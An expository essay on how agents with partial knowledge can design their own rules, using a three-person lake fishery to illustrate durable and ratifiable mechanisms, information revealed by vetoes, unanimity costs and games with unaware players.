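# Decentralised norm design by agents who each know only part of the game

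## What norms and games are, and what an agent may not know

In decentralised norm design, agents make the rules that they themselves will have to follow. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a fisher, a household, a firm or a computer program. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities in Spain, Switzerland, Japan and the United States that ran shared resources under rules they had made themselves. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have looked for ways to give groups of programs rules that stop them from interfering with each other, and some have tried to let the programs write those rules.

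Writing rules is hard in these groups because no agent understands the whole situation. Each agent knows its own circumstances and sees some of what the others do, but it may never have thought of something very important.

### Norms and institutions

A norm is a rule about what the agents in a group may, must or must not do. It can be a written law or just a habit that people expect of one another. *On-line norm synthesis for open Multi-Agent Systems* (Morales, 2015), a doctoral thesis on rules for groups of programs, describes Boella and van der Torre's classification of norms. A regulative norm, such as the rule that drivers must give way to ambulances, governs something people could do without the norm. A constitutive norm creates the thing it governs, as the rules of chess create the game. A procedural norm sets a consequence, such as a ticket for a driver who does not give way. The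 ticket is a sanction, which is a penalty for breaking a norm.

Some norms require no sacrifice from anyone. Once everyone drives on the left, for example, no driver gains by switching to the right. Other norms require individuals to give something up for the group, such as by carrying litter until they find a bin. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call the first kind conventions and reserve "norm" for rules that social reward and punishment hold in place. The broader sense of "norm", which covers both, is more convenient when one does not know in advance which kind a group will need.

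An institution is a set of norms together with the procedures for applying, enforcing and changing them. Ostrom distinguished three levels of rules within an institution. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis later turned these into logic for software in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*. In a fishery, an operational rule might limit the number of nets. A collective-choice rule settles who sets that number and how they vote on it. A constitutional rule settles who may choose the voting procedure. Lower-level rules are easier to change than higher-level ones, and people normally treat the voting procedure as fixed while they argue about the nets.

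### The public goods game

A game, in the technical sense, is a description of a situation in which each agent's result depends on what the others do. It lists the players, the moves open to each, what each can observe, and the payoff each gets from every outcome. Pitt and colleagues use one called the linear public goods game to analyse systems, such as sensor networks, whose members must supply the resource they all draw on. Each of n members holds one unit of the resource and contributes some part of it, r_i, between 0 and 1. Member i then receives

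u_i = (α/n)·Σr_j + β(1 − r_i), where α > β and α/n < β.

The first term is i's equal share of the return on everyone's total contributions. The second is the value of what i kept. For each unit contributed, the group receives α and the contributor gives up β. Since α > β, the group gains. But the contributor gets back only α/n, and since α/n < β, the contributor loses.

Take four players with α = 2 and β = 1, and let each contribute everything or nothing.

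| Number contributing | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each who withholds | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |

Suppose all four contribute. If one of them withheld her unit, she would lose 0.5 from her share of the return but keep a unit worth 1, so her payoff would rise from 2 to 2.5. She would gain the same 0.5 however many of the others contributed, so game theorists call withholding a dominant strategy. If all four withhold, each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if all contributed.

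A norm can repair this. Suppose the four agree that anyone who withholds loses 0.6. A player who withholds now gains 0.5 but loses 0.6, so contributing is the better choice whatever the others do. This penalty is easy to work out only because the payoffs are the same for everyone and everyone knows them. If a unit kept back is worth 1.5 to one player instead of 1, she gains 1 by withholding and loses only 0.6, so she still withholds. Only a penalty above 1 would make her contribute, and the others cannot work that out without knowing what a kept unit is worth to her. They also have to be able to see who withheld.

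The penalty changed the game that the four were playing. More generally, a mechanism is a procedure that turns what agents report or do into a collective decision, and so fixes the game they play. Auctions and elections are mechanisms. The designer is whoever chooses the mechanism, usually with the aim of making good behaviour in the agents' own interest. Designers especially value incentive compatibility, which means that honest reporting is each agent's best choice if the others are honest too. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of an online course, describes mechanism design as "top down" because it assumes a designer with enough control over the agents' environment to set the rules. In decentralised norm design, the agents have to do the designer's job among themselves, with less information than the textbook designer has.

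### Three users of a lake

Ruth, Tomas and Ines fish the same lake. The lake is a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep people out and that any fish one person catches is no longer available to the others. Fish stocks are falling and the three want a rule, but each of them lacks a different kind of knowledge.

Ruth's boat is old and expensive to run. A limit of four days a week might ruin her or merely annoy her, and only she knows which. This is private information, and economists call its possible values (low costs, high costs) her types. Tomas and Ines can ask her, but she has a reason to exaggerate her costs.

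Tomas lands his fish on the far shore after dark, so the other two see his boat go out but never see what he brings back. They have partial observation, meaning they see only some of the events that matter to the group. This should affect the rule they write. A limit on the catch would be useless to them because they couldn't check it, but they can check a limit on days at sea from the jetty.

None of the three has ever thought that waste running off their boat sheds might be killing the young fish. This is unawareness, which is different from considering a possibility and judging it unlikely. They cannot set out to close this gap, as they could the other two, because nobody asks about a possibility that has not occurred to them. They may also mistake it for a different problem. If the stock keeps falling after they limit their days at sea, Ruth and Ines will probably conclude that Tomas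 is cheating, and they may respond with stricter monitoring, which will not help the fish.

Game theorists have long had names for the first two gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes incomplete information, which concerns the structure of the game (who is playing, with what moves and payoffs), from imperfect information, which concerns the moves players have already made. Ruth's costs fall under incomplete information and Tomas's catch under imperfect information, but the polluted water doesn't fit neatly under either.

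### Why theorists assume that everyone knows the game

Ordinary game theory assumes that the structure of the game is common knowledge, which is a stronger condition than every player knowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student has heard privately that the instructor will be late. This is mutual knowledge, because each student knows it, but each may think that nobody else does. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

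Theorists have a good reason for assuming so much. The assumption matters little in the public goods game above, because withholding is each player's best choice whatever the others think or do. It matters more in most games. The same encyclopedia entry retells David Hume's case of two farmers who need each other's help at harvest and whose corn ripens at different times. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first. She reasons that her neighbour, once he has his harvest in, will have nothing more to gain from her and will not return the favour. So she refuses, and both lose part of their crop. Her reasoning depends on knowing his payoffs and knowing that he acts on them. Without that knowledge, neither she nor the theorist can predict what he will do. Games with more moves require players to know more, until each needs to know what the other knows about what the first one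 knows.

In the 1960s, John Harsanyi found a way to apply this approach to games with private information. His method treats Ruth's costs as the result of a lottery held before the game begins. Everyone knows the odds, but only Ruth sees the result. Her costs remain secret, yet the game as a whole, including the lottery, is common knowledge again. The method works for anything the players can list and put odds on. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), which relaxes the assumption that the game is common knowledge, notes that all such techniques require players who are at least aware of every possible move, so the lake users cannot apply them to a danger that has not occurred to them.

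More importantly for rule-making, if everyone already knows the game, as this assumption has it, then finding a good rule is a calculation that any member of the group or any outsider could do equally well. But Ruth, Tomas and Ines first have to find out what game they are in, and they may disagree about it. Pitt and colleagues take this as the normal condition of the open computer systems they study, which have no central controller, common goal or common knowledge.

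### Taking part in making the rules

An agent who knows only part of the game can still contribute to its rules by requesting a change, proposing a rule or voting, each of which requires a different amount of knowledge. Requesting a change requires the least. Ruth can say that the four-day limit is hurting her and leave the remedy to someone else. Proposing is harder because the agent must draft the rule. Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2020), in *A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS*, separate requesting from proposing because they do not expect an ordinary participant to have the history and expertise that proper drafting needs. Voting requires an agent only to compare the options offered. When those whom a proposed rule would bind vote on whether to accept it, the vote is a ratification, and the status quo is what happens if they refuse. A bad status quo, such as unlimited fishing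 on a dying lake, can make a mediocre rule acceptable to everybody.

Agents also take part by complying, at least where they are free to disobey, because a rule that everyone ignores soon stops being a norm in practice. They can also take part by sanctioning others. If Ines stops lending Tomas her winch after he goes out on a fifth day, she is enforcing the limit even though she holds no office.

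Compliance and sanctions can even produce a norm on their own, which researchers call norm emergence. In an example game from Morales, agents wearing red or blue T-shirts meet in random pairs. Each agent sees only its partner's shirt and picks its next colour from memory of past partners. After enough rounds, all the agents should be wearing the same colour, though none ever saw the whole group or proposed anything. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (2017) defines a stable norm as having emerged once a majority of agents keep to the same strategy over time.

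Norm synthesis is the deliberate construction of explicit norms. Morales counts emergence as a form of synthesis because the agents make norms while they interact. Morris-Martin and colleagues contrast the two, which is clearer. Emergence doesn't require anyone to have an overview, but the agents mostly choose among options they had at the start, such as red or blue, or left or right. Since nobody writes the result down, different parts of the group can also settle on different norms without noticing. An explicit norm can be read, disputed and amended, but someone has to draft it.

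Synthesis can happen before a system runs or while it runs. Off-line design, done beforehand, means listing every state the system could reach, marking the bad ones, writing norms that prevent them, and building those norms into the agents. Morales objects that the list becomes unmanageable in any large system, and that in an open system, where unfamiliar agents come and go, the designer cannot know how they will behave. As the lake example shows, a designer also cannot list a state she has not thought of. Revising the norms on-line, while the system runs, makes it possible to respond to surprises, but does not by itself give the agents any say. Morris-Martin and colleagues found that most of the on-line methods they reviewed relied on a central mechanism that had access to all information and took no input from participants. In 2020 they knew of one decentralised exception.

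### Central and decentralised, part by part

Dafoe and colleagues distinguished centralised from decentralised institutions in 2020, before language-model agents were a common subject of such research. In a centralised institution, an authority can shape the rules and limit what participants do. A decentralised institution has no single trusted authority to make and enforce decisions for the group, and its structure often grows out of the agents' interactions. They added that institutions also vary in how formal and how deliberately designed they are, and that these properties tend to go together, though not always. In file-sharing, for instance, users may begin by refusing to share with people who never share back. Later the network's operators can build nearly the same rule into the software, which then enforces it in place of the users by slowing the service for anyone who shares nothing.

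Mixtures of this kind are common. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the reverse example, in which a government issues identity papers to software agents and the agents decide for themselves whom to shun. Calling a whole institution "decentralised" is therefore less informative than asking who knows what, who proposes, ratifies and enforces its rules, and what part of it remains central.

The last of these is the easiest to overlook. The district council might settle a good deal of the outcome before anyone proposes a rule, for example by deciding that any two of Ruth, Tomas and Ines can bind the third, or that the campers on the north shore do not count as users of the lake. The three would still look entirely self-governing, because they would draft the limit, vote on it and police it themselves.

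## Voting on a mechanism when each voter has private information

Suppose a mediator asks Ruth, Tomas and Ines to vote on a limit of four fishing days a week, which will take effect only if all three agree. Ruth votes no, so the limit fails, but her vote gives the other two a reason to think her boat is expensive to run. If Tomas expects her to go bankrupt, he can fish hard through one bad year and have more of the lake to himself afterwards. Ruth can foresee this, so she may vote for a limit she dislikes to keep her costs secret.

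Voting on a rule is therefore itself a game, which the voters play before the game that the rule will govern. In most of mechanism design, a designer picks the mechanism. A smaller literature, dating from the early 1980s, covers which mechanisms can survive a vote by the people they bind when those people already hold private information.

### Decision rules and efficiency

A decision rule assigns a decision to every possible combination of the agents' types, such as "four days a week if Ruth's costs are high, three if they are low". The group can apply this rule only to the costs that Ruth reports, and she may lie. Theorists handle this with the revelation principle, which Roger Myerson, in a lecture on the Nobel Prize website (2018), credits to several theorists working around 1980, including himself. An equilibrium of a game is a pattern of behaviour that no agent would gain by departing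 from alone. For any equilibrium of any game the agents might play, there is an incentive-compatible decision rule that leads to the same decisions when everyone reports honestly. So to find out what a group can achieve, a theorist needs to examine only incentive-compatible rules, under which no agent gains by lying when the others are honest.

How good a rule looks depends on when one judges it. At the ex ante stage, no agent has learned their own type. At the interim stage, each agent knows only their own type. At the ex post stage, all types are known. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency, which differ in when they measure welfare and in whether they account for the need to keep agents honest.

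The most important concept for voting is incentive efficiency at the interim stage. A rule is efficient in this sense if no other incentive-compatible rule would make some type of some agent better off and no type worse off. The test includes types that no agent actually has. A change that would help Ruth if her costs were high but hurt her if they were low does not count as an improvement, even if her costs are in fact high and she would vote for it.

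### An efficient rule that everyone votes to drop

Holmstrom and Myerson gave an example in which the agents may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. The same thing can happen on the lake. In a version without Ines, Ruth and Tomas choose between no closed season, a short one and a long one. Ruth is either about to retire and wants to fish while she can, or staying for decades and wants the stock to recover. Tomas either has savings or is in debt, and a long closure would ruin him if he is in debt. Each knows only their own situation and thinks the other's two possible situations are equally likely.

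| | No closure | Short closure | Long closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, retiring | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth, staying | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| Tomas, with savings | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Tomas, in debt | 2 | 1 | −8 |

Under their existing rule, there is a short closure if Tomas reports debts. If he reports savings, there is no closure if Ruth reports that she is retiring, and a long one if she reports that she is staying.

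Neither of them can gain on average by lying. If Ruth is retiring, she gets 2 or 1 by saying so, depending on Tomas, which averages 1.5. She would average 0.5 by claiming to stay. If she is staying, she averages 6.5 by saying so and would average 2 by claiming to retire. If Tomas is in debt, he gets 1 from the short closure by saying so and would average −3 by claiming to have savings. If he has savings, he averages 1 by saying so (2 if Ruth is retiring, 0 if she is staying) and would get 1 in either case by claiming debts.

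When Ruth is retiring and Tomas is in debt, they get a short closure even though both would prefer none. The short closure is needed to keep Tomas from lying. If there were no closure in that case, Tomas could claim to be in debt when he has savings and average 1.5 instead of 1.

This rule gives Ruth and Tomas an average total payoff of 5, and no incentive-compatible rule gives them more. For any rule, let S be the average total payoff, and let g be half of what Tomas with savings gains on average by being honest. The sum S + 3g splits into four parts, one for each combination of types. The four decisions above maximise each part, so the largest possible sum is 5. An incentive-compatible rule has g ≥ 0, so its S cannot exceed 5. A rule that helped some type and hurt none would have an S above 5, so it could not be incentive compatible. This rule is therefore incentive efficient.

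Now someone proposes to scrap the rule and have no closure. Tomas would get 2 for certain instead of an average of 1, whatever the state of his finances, so he votes yes. If Ruth is retiring, she would get 2 instead of 1.5, so she votes yes too. She would object only if she were staying, because her payoff would then fall from 6.5 to 0.

An efficient rule can lose such a vote because Tomas doesn't know beforehand whether Ruth would also gain. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* recounts Holmstrom and Myerson's result that one can establish a rule's efficiency by checking only events that are common knowledge among the agents. Ruth's retirement is not common knowledge until her vote reveals it.

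The proposal does damage even when it fails. If Ruth is staying and votes no, Tomas learns that she is staying. If he has savings, he now knows that an honest report will bring a long closure, worth 0 to him, so he claims debts and gets a short one, worth 1. Ruth ends up with 4 instead of her average of 6.5. Dutta and Vohra (2001), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, run into the same problem, that voters can learn something from a proposal's failure and then stop reporting honestly. For one of their results, they therefore require an existing rule under which honest reporting is best even for an agent who knows everyone else's type, which is a strong requirement.

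### Rules that survive a vote

Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can resist unanimous rejection of this kind. Evans and Reiche (2013), in *Mechanism Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, state the test in its simplest form. A neutral third party offers an alternative rule to the agents, who already know their own types. The existing rule is durable if the agents would never all vote to switch, whatever the alternative and whatever their types.

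Holmstrom and Myerson proved that efficient durable rules exist, so a group need not give up incentive efficiency to get a rule that lasts. But such a rule can favour one voter and leave the group with a lower total payoff. On the lake, "no closure, whatever anyone reports" is durable because it gives Tomas 2, the most he can ever get, so he has no reason to vote for anything else. It is also incentive efficient, since any change would leave one of his types worse off. Under this rule, the average total payoff is 3 instead of 5, and Ruth gets nothing if she is staying.

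Ruth and Tomas could have avoided the trouble by committing earlier. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, compares agents who agree on a mechanism before they learn their private information with agents who bargain afterwards. The early group can arguably reach an incentive-efficient result, while the late group may face further restrictions because information leaks out as they bargain over mechanisms. Crawford's more surprising result is that these restrictions depend on the procedure. At least one set of rules for choosing mechanisms lets late bargainers reach every incentive-efficient result that early commitment would have allowed. In Ostrom's terms, a good enough constitutional rule can make up for committing late, although someone has to settle that rule first.

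Durability also concerns only votes by the whole group. Dutta and Vohra ask what happens if some agents can break away and make their own arrangement. They allow a breakaway group to use a member's private information only if her claim is credible, meaning that she would prefer the new arrangement if the claim were true but not otherwise. In one of their examples, a trader offers half a unit of a good that she owns only if her claim about the market is true. Her partner can believe her, because she could not make the trade if she were lying. In a variant with only one good, the trader just asks for a little more of it. She would want that whether or not her claim were true, so her partner has no reason to believe her.

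In the version with two goods, no agreement is safe from a credible breakaway. Holmstrom and Myerson's guarantee that a durable rule exists therefore does not extend to groups in which a few members can leave together, as they usually can among fishers, firms and open computer networks.

Serrano and Vohra (2005), in *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, found that results like these mostly do not depend on the details of the ballot. They let coalitions vote on replacing the status quo with any mechanism the coalition could operate, and called a status quo resilient if no equilibrium of any such vote overturned it. The resilient arrangements were the same ones that passed Dutta and Vohra's credibility test. It does matter whether a mediator can collect the members' private reports and make the new arrangement depend on the combination, because this lets a coalition mount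 challenges that its members could not organise by themselves.

### What a veto tells the others

A failed proposal often changes the status quo, although Serrano and Vohra assume it doesn't. When firms fail to agree on a cartel, for example, they go back to competing, and how they compete depends on what each now believes about the others. Cramton and Palfrey (1990) model this situation in *Ratifiable Mechanisms* and call it a ratification game.

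An outsider with no private information proposes an incentive-compatible mechanism. The agents, each knowing their own type, vote for or against it simultaneously. The mechanism binds them if they all accept it. Otherwise, they update their beliefs about whoever vetoed it and then play the status quo game.

The difficult question is what they should now believe. The usual assumption in mechanism design is that they learn nothing. Cramton and Palfrey find this implausible, since a surprised agent would surely ask who could have gained from a veto. They call the set of types that the others suspect the veto set, V. For each type t of the vetoing agent, let U(t, V) be what t would get from the proposed mechanism, minus what t gets in the status quo game when the others believe that the vetoer's type is in V. The veto set is credible if

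U(t, V) ≤ 0 for every type t in V, and U(t, V) ≥ 0 for every type t outside V.

A set of an agent's types is a credible veto set if, when the others believe a vetoer's type is in that set, types in the set do at least as well by vetoing and all other types do at least as well by accepting. A mechanism is ratifiable if, for each agent, either no credible veto set exists or there is one whose types are all indifferent between vetoing and accepting. If an agent has credible veto sets and each contains a type that strictly gains by vetoing, acceptance will not be unanimous.

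Their main example is a cartel of two firms. Each firm's cost of producing a unit is its own secret, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The market price is 1 minus the two firms' total output. Under the proposed cartel, both report their costs, the cheaper firm produces what a monopolist would, the other produces nothing, and they share the revenue in a way that makes honesty pay. Without the cartel, each firm chooses its own output without knowing the other's. (Their customers, who would pay the monopoly price, have no vote.)

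A firm with cost c expects a profit of [1/8 + (1 − c)³]/6 from the cartel. If it competes, it expects (k − c)²/4, where k is the cost above which it would not produce at all. The value of k depends on how much the other firm is likely to produce. It is about 0.83 if a veto teaches the other firm nothing. Cramton and Palfrey show that there is exactly one credible veto set, which contains all costs from 0 to 0.444, and that k rises to 0.89 if the other firm believes the vetoer's cost lies in that range. Their formulas give these expected profits:

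| Firm's cost | In the cartel | Competing, if a veto reveals nothing | Competing, if a veto signals a cost below 0.444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.188 | 0.172 | 0.198 |
| 0.22 | 0.100 | 0.093 | 0.112 |
| 0.444 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.049 |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.009 |

If a veto revealed nothing, every type would join the cartel. Even the type that gains least, with a cost of 0.22, would expect a profit of 0.100 in the cartel instead of 0.093 under ordinary competition. But low-cost firms gain much less from the cartel than high-cost firms do, so a veto suggests a low cost. The other firm then expects its rival to produce heavily and cuts its own expected output from about 0.17 to 0.11. This raises the profit of a vetoer with a cost of 0.22 to 0.112, more than the cartel offered. The signal is believable because high-cost firms would lose by sending it. A firm with a cost of 0.7 would also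 be treated as low-cost if it vetoed, but it would earn only 0.009 instead of 0.025, so it accepts. The cartel therefore fails, although every type would have preferred it to ordinary competition.

The result depends on how people interpret an event they did not expect, and game theorists disagree about that. The intuitive criterion, a well-known standard, excludes only types that could not gain from a veto whatever the others then believed. In the cartel this leaves costs from 0 to 0.562, so the other firm may believe that the vetoer's cost is exactly 0.562. It would then expect a fairly weak rival and produce slightly more than if it had learned nothing (about 0.19 instead of 0.17), so no type would gain from a veto and the cartel would survive. Cramton and Palfrey object that such a belief is inconsistent, because the suspected type would not gain by vetoing. They also show that a stricter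 standard, called divinity, eliminates the cartel, as their own does. Their case is stronger if firms reason carefully about each other, but it assumes that a manager who has just received an unexpected refusal will solve for a self-consistent set of suspects.

### When a veto backfires

A veto can also hurt the vetoer because of what others infer from it. Cramton and Palfrey describe a buyer and a seller negotiating over an object, each with a secret valuation. If they reject the proposed mechanism, they can go to an arbitrator, who finds out both valuations at some expense and splits any gain equally, but only if both agree to go. Sellers who value the object highly gain least from the mechanism, so a seller's veto suggests a high valuation. That would leave little to split, so the buyer becomes less willing to pay for arbitration. This makes the status quo worse for anyone who vetoes,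 so more mechanisms can win approval than if nobody learned anything from a veto.

Litigation works more like the cartel. A defendant who rejects a settlement suggests that he is not very liable, which makes a plaintiff who believes him less likely to go to court. So whether learning from a veto helps or hurts agreement depends on which types gain least from the proposal, and on how others act when they think they face one of those types.

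The same two firms can show both effects. Suppose the proposal is now a small minimum quantity, instead of a cartel, that any firm must meet if it produces at all. Without the minimum, a firm with a cost just below 0.83 would produce a tiny amount at a tiny profit. The minimum shuts it out. Under the usual assumption that a veto reveals nothing, this firm would veto and the proposal would fail. But a veto now suggests a high cost, so the other firm produces more and the vetoer's small profit disappears. The minimum quantity is therefore ratifiable.

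Cramton and Palfrey show that some ratifiable mechanism always exists, because the agents can write down as a rule what they would have done anyway. Their result does not guarantee any improvement on the status quo.

A group might also design the consequences of a veto. Balzer and Schneider (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment*, study a proposed mechanism that competes with a status quo game, where everyone can see who vetoed. In an earlier model by Celik and Peters, the best available mechanism may be one that some types reject. Balzer and Schneider let the parties arrange for partial information about themselves to become public after a veto, chosen to make the status quo less attractive to the vetoer. If the threat works, nobody vetoes and the information never comes out. They argue that this simplifies the designer's task, especially when there are many mechanisms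 to choose from. The arrangement requires agents who will reliably release the information in the agreed form, and the lake has no obvious candidate.

### The price of unanimous consent

In bilateral trade, the status quo is no sale and a veto normally doesn't affect what happens next, but private information still causes losses. Suppose Ruth holds a permit for one day's fishing, worth s to her and b to Tomas. Each value is private and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The sale is worthwhile whenever b is greater than s. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can bring about every worthwhile sale in a setting like this if neither side can expect to gain by lying, either may refuse to take part, and no outsider puts in money.

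If the price is halfway between their two reports, Ruth will overstate her value and Tomas will understate his, and they will miss some worthwhile sales. To remove the temptation, each one's price must not depend on their own report. Ruth could receive b, the value Tomas reports, while Tomas pays s, the value she reports. Both would then be honest, because each would collect the entire gain, b − s. But the sale creates that gain only once, so someone else would have to supply the second b − s. Averaged over all possible pairs of values, this subsidy would be 1/6. The best they can do without a subsidy is to trade only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. Their average gain is then 9/64, or about 0.141, compared with about 0.167 if they made every worthwhile sale.

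The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), describing the work behind that year's economics prize, says an important insight of mechanism design is that consensus decisions are frequently incompatible with economic efficiency. It adds that the theory helps to justify funding public goods through taxes. The conflict between consensus and efficiency is uncomfortable for people who make their own rules, because a veto is the surest protection for a member whose costs the others cannot see. If they keep the veto, they will sometimes miss agreements that would have benefited everyone.

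### Changing the result afterwards

Suppose now that b exceeds s by 0.1. The best mechanism without a subsidy produces no sale, although a sale would benefit both Ruth and Tomas, so they may well start haggling afterwards. If they expect to haggle, they will no longer report honestly. Neeman and Pavlov (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Mechanism Design*, therefore ask for mechanisms that are safe from renegotiation both before and after the agents play them.

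If three or more agents all know each other's payoffs, every efficient decision rule has a renegotiation-proof mechanism that implements it. Two such agents need a Groves mechanism, which sets payments so that each agent's payoff rises and falls with the total gain, as in the scheme where Ruth received b and Tomas paid s. The payments must also balance, which is generally impossible when preferences vary in any nontrivial way. If the agents instead have independent private information, balanced payments can match the Groves payments on average. But in bilateral trade, and in standard models of regulation and lawsuits, no such payments leave every type willing to take part. Neeman and Pavlov conclude that we should not expect institutions whose rules stay fixed in such settings.

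Their deliberately severe standard requires a mechanism to withstand every alternative that anyone might propose to the agents, whereas under earlier definitions, including durability and ratifiability, some mechanism always passed. Evans and Reiche reach a more hopeful result by considering a narrower threat. In their model, a planner sets up a mechanism between a principal, such as a seller, and an agent, such as a buyer, whose type is private. Once the agent has sent a message, the principal may propose a new mechanism. If the agent told the truth, the principal would use it to take all the remaining gain. So the agent sometimes understates his type, and his message shows only that it is at least as high as he says. Given only that information, the principal does best by offering the planner's original mechanism again, and the agent then picks what he would have picked if both had been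 bound to it from the start.

This works for a large class of decision rules. They must be incentive compatible, must give every type at least as high a decision (for instance, as large a quantity) as the principal would have chosen without the planner, and must not rise too steeply from one type to the next. It also requires that only one side has private information and that the other side makes the offer, whereas all three users of the lake have private information.

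### What the models take for granted

These models all isolate the effects of voting by leaving out a step that most self-governing groups have to take themselves, in which a member drafts the rule. In Cramton and Palfrey's model, the agents know their own types and hold a veto, but an uninformed third party writes the proposal. They need this assumption because a proposal can reveal as much as a vote. If Ruth suggested a limit of five days, the others would start guessing at her costs before anybody voted. Serrano and Vohra likewise insist that no particular agent should appear to have made the proposal.

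Someone must also enforce the agreement. Cramton and Palfrey suggest that the agents could stop themselves from renegotiating by signing a court-enforced contract to pay a third party a large sum if they ever did. They acknowledge that the third party would accept a small bribe to cancel the contract, since it gets nothing unless the agents renegotiate. The arrangement therefore depends on the third party's honesty.

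The agents must also start with the same prior probabilities. Tomas may not know whether Ruth is retiring, but she has to know how likely he thinks it is, or she cannot work out what he will infer from her vote. Cramton and Palfrey also assume that the agents' types are independent, which they admit is far from innocuous. If everyone on the lake buys the same fuel, for example, Ruth's high costs would be evidence that Tomas's are high too.

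Like Harsanyi's method, these models cover only possibilities that every voter has thought of, so they leave out the waste running off the boat sheds. Mechanisms for agents who are unaware of some outcomes need a different theory.

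## Choosing rules when some agents cannot conceive of parts of the game

A player cannot assign a probability to a possibility she has never thought of, and this changes what players do even in a very small game.

### A move that one player does not know about

Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo begin *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* with such a game. Player A can end the game at once, which gives each player 1, or pass the move to player B. B can then choose "across", which gives A 0 and B 2, or "down", which gives A 2 and B 3. If both players know all this, A expects B to choose down, so she passes the move and they get 2 and 3.

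Suppose instead that A does not know that down exists. She thinks passing would leave her with nothing, so she ends the game and each gets 1. Passing followed by down is still an equilibrium in the usual sense but useless as a prediction, because A cannot expect a move she has never thought of.

Doubt about the other player's awareness can cause the same loss. Suppose both players know every move, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has not thought of down. If B would choose down whenever he knew of it, passing gives A an average of 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 only if p is below one half. If p is higher, A does not pass, and both players get 1 even though they both understand the game completely.

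Halpern and Rêgo analyse such cases by writing down a separate game for each view that a player might hold. An equilibrium gives each player a strategy for every game she might believe she is playing, and each strategy must be a best response within that game. They treat a player who has just discovered a move almost as a new person, because her earlier self could not have planned for the discovery. They prove that every game of this kind has at least one equilibrium. They also let a player suspect that her opponent has a move that she herself cannot name. She adds a placeholder for that move to her view of the game and guesses what would follow, much as a chess program scores a position without playing it to the end.

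### Discovering moves by playing

Game theorists often justify an equilibrium as the point at which people who play repeatedly have nothing left to learn. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that this justification fails if playing the game can reveal a new move. Such a discovery differs from learning, which rules out possibilities, because it adds one that the player had not conceived of.

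In one example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it to a worker. She knows of two things the worker might do, and delegating is better for her either way. The worker also has a third option, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes the third option, and she discovers it. The next time, she does the job herself. Both behaved rationally in the first round, but they would never repeat that round, so Schipper does not call it an equilibrium.

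Schipper calls a game self-confirming if playing it reveals nothing new to anyone. Repeated play always ends in a self-confirming game, because players never lose awareness and have only finitely many moves to discover. Even then, the players may understand the game differently. In an extended version of the example, the employer has a follow-up move that would give both of them their best result, but the worker does not know about it. The employer can use it only if the worker first picks an option that looks bad to him, so he never picks it. After one round she stops delegating, and he never finds out what he missed. She would gain by telling him, but she has no way to do so within the game. Schipper adds that in other games nobody has any reason to point out what another player has missed.

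The lake users could get stuck in the same way if they blame Tomas for every fall in the stock and never think of the boat sheds.

### Why people keep quiet

Someone who does think of the sheds may prefer not to mention them. In many markets, buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence. If buyers know that every used boat has an inspection report, the seller with the best report will show it. Buyers will then assume that any hidden report is worse, so the seller with the next-best report will show hers too, and so on. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, cite a result that this reasoning fails when buyers may be unaware of something a report could cover. A buyer who has never heard of hull rot does not notice that the seller is silent about it, and cannot ask for an inspection.

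In *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, Pram and Schipper (2025) design a mechanism that pays people to share what they know. One of their motivating examples is the American stealth aircraft. In 1975, a Lockheed engineer came across a Soviet mathematician's work on calculating how strongly a surface reflects radar, and Lockheed later beat Northrop in a contest to build a demonstrator. The military kept each firm's design secret from the other. Pram and Schipper ask whether the military should have compensated Lockheed and shown its idea to Northrop, which might have built the aircraft for less.

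Awareness is different from information. In an earlier draft, Pram and Schipper imagine a contractor who says that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded bomb. The statement is true whether or not there is a bomb, so it carries no information. But a buyer who hears it can now ask every bidder what a bomb would cost them.

### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule

The payments in this mechanism extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule. Suppose a fishing permit is worth 6 to Ruth, 4 to Tomas and 1 to Ines. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the permit and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Ruth wins and pays 4. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays, so she cannot do better than bid 6. Bidding less would either change nothing or lose her a permit priced below its value to her, and bidding more would either change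 nothing or win her the permit at a price above that value.

The 4 that Ruth pays is also what her presence costs the others, since Tomas would otherwise have had the permit. The VCG rule applies this principle to any group decision. Each agent reports what every option is worth to her, and the group picks the option x* with the highest total value. In Clarke's version, agent i then pays

p_i = max_x Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) − Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x*),

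where v_j(x) is the value that agent j reports for option x. The first term is the most the others could have had if i's wishes did not count, and the second is what they actually get. Subtracting p_i from i's own value leaves the total value of x* to the whole group, minus an amount that i cannot influence. So she wants the group to choose the option with the highest total, and reporting honestly is the way to make sure that it does.

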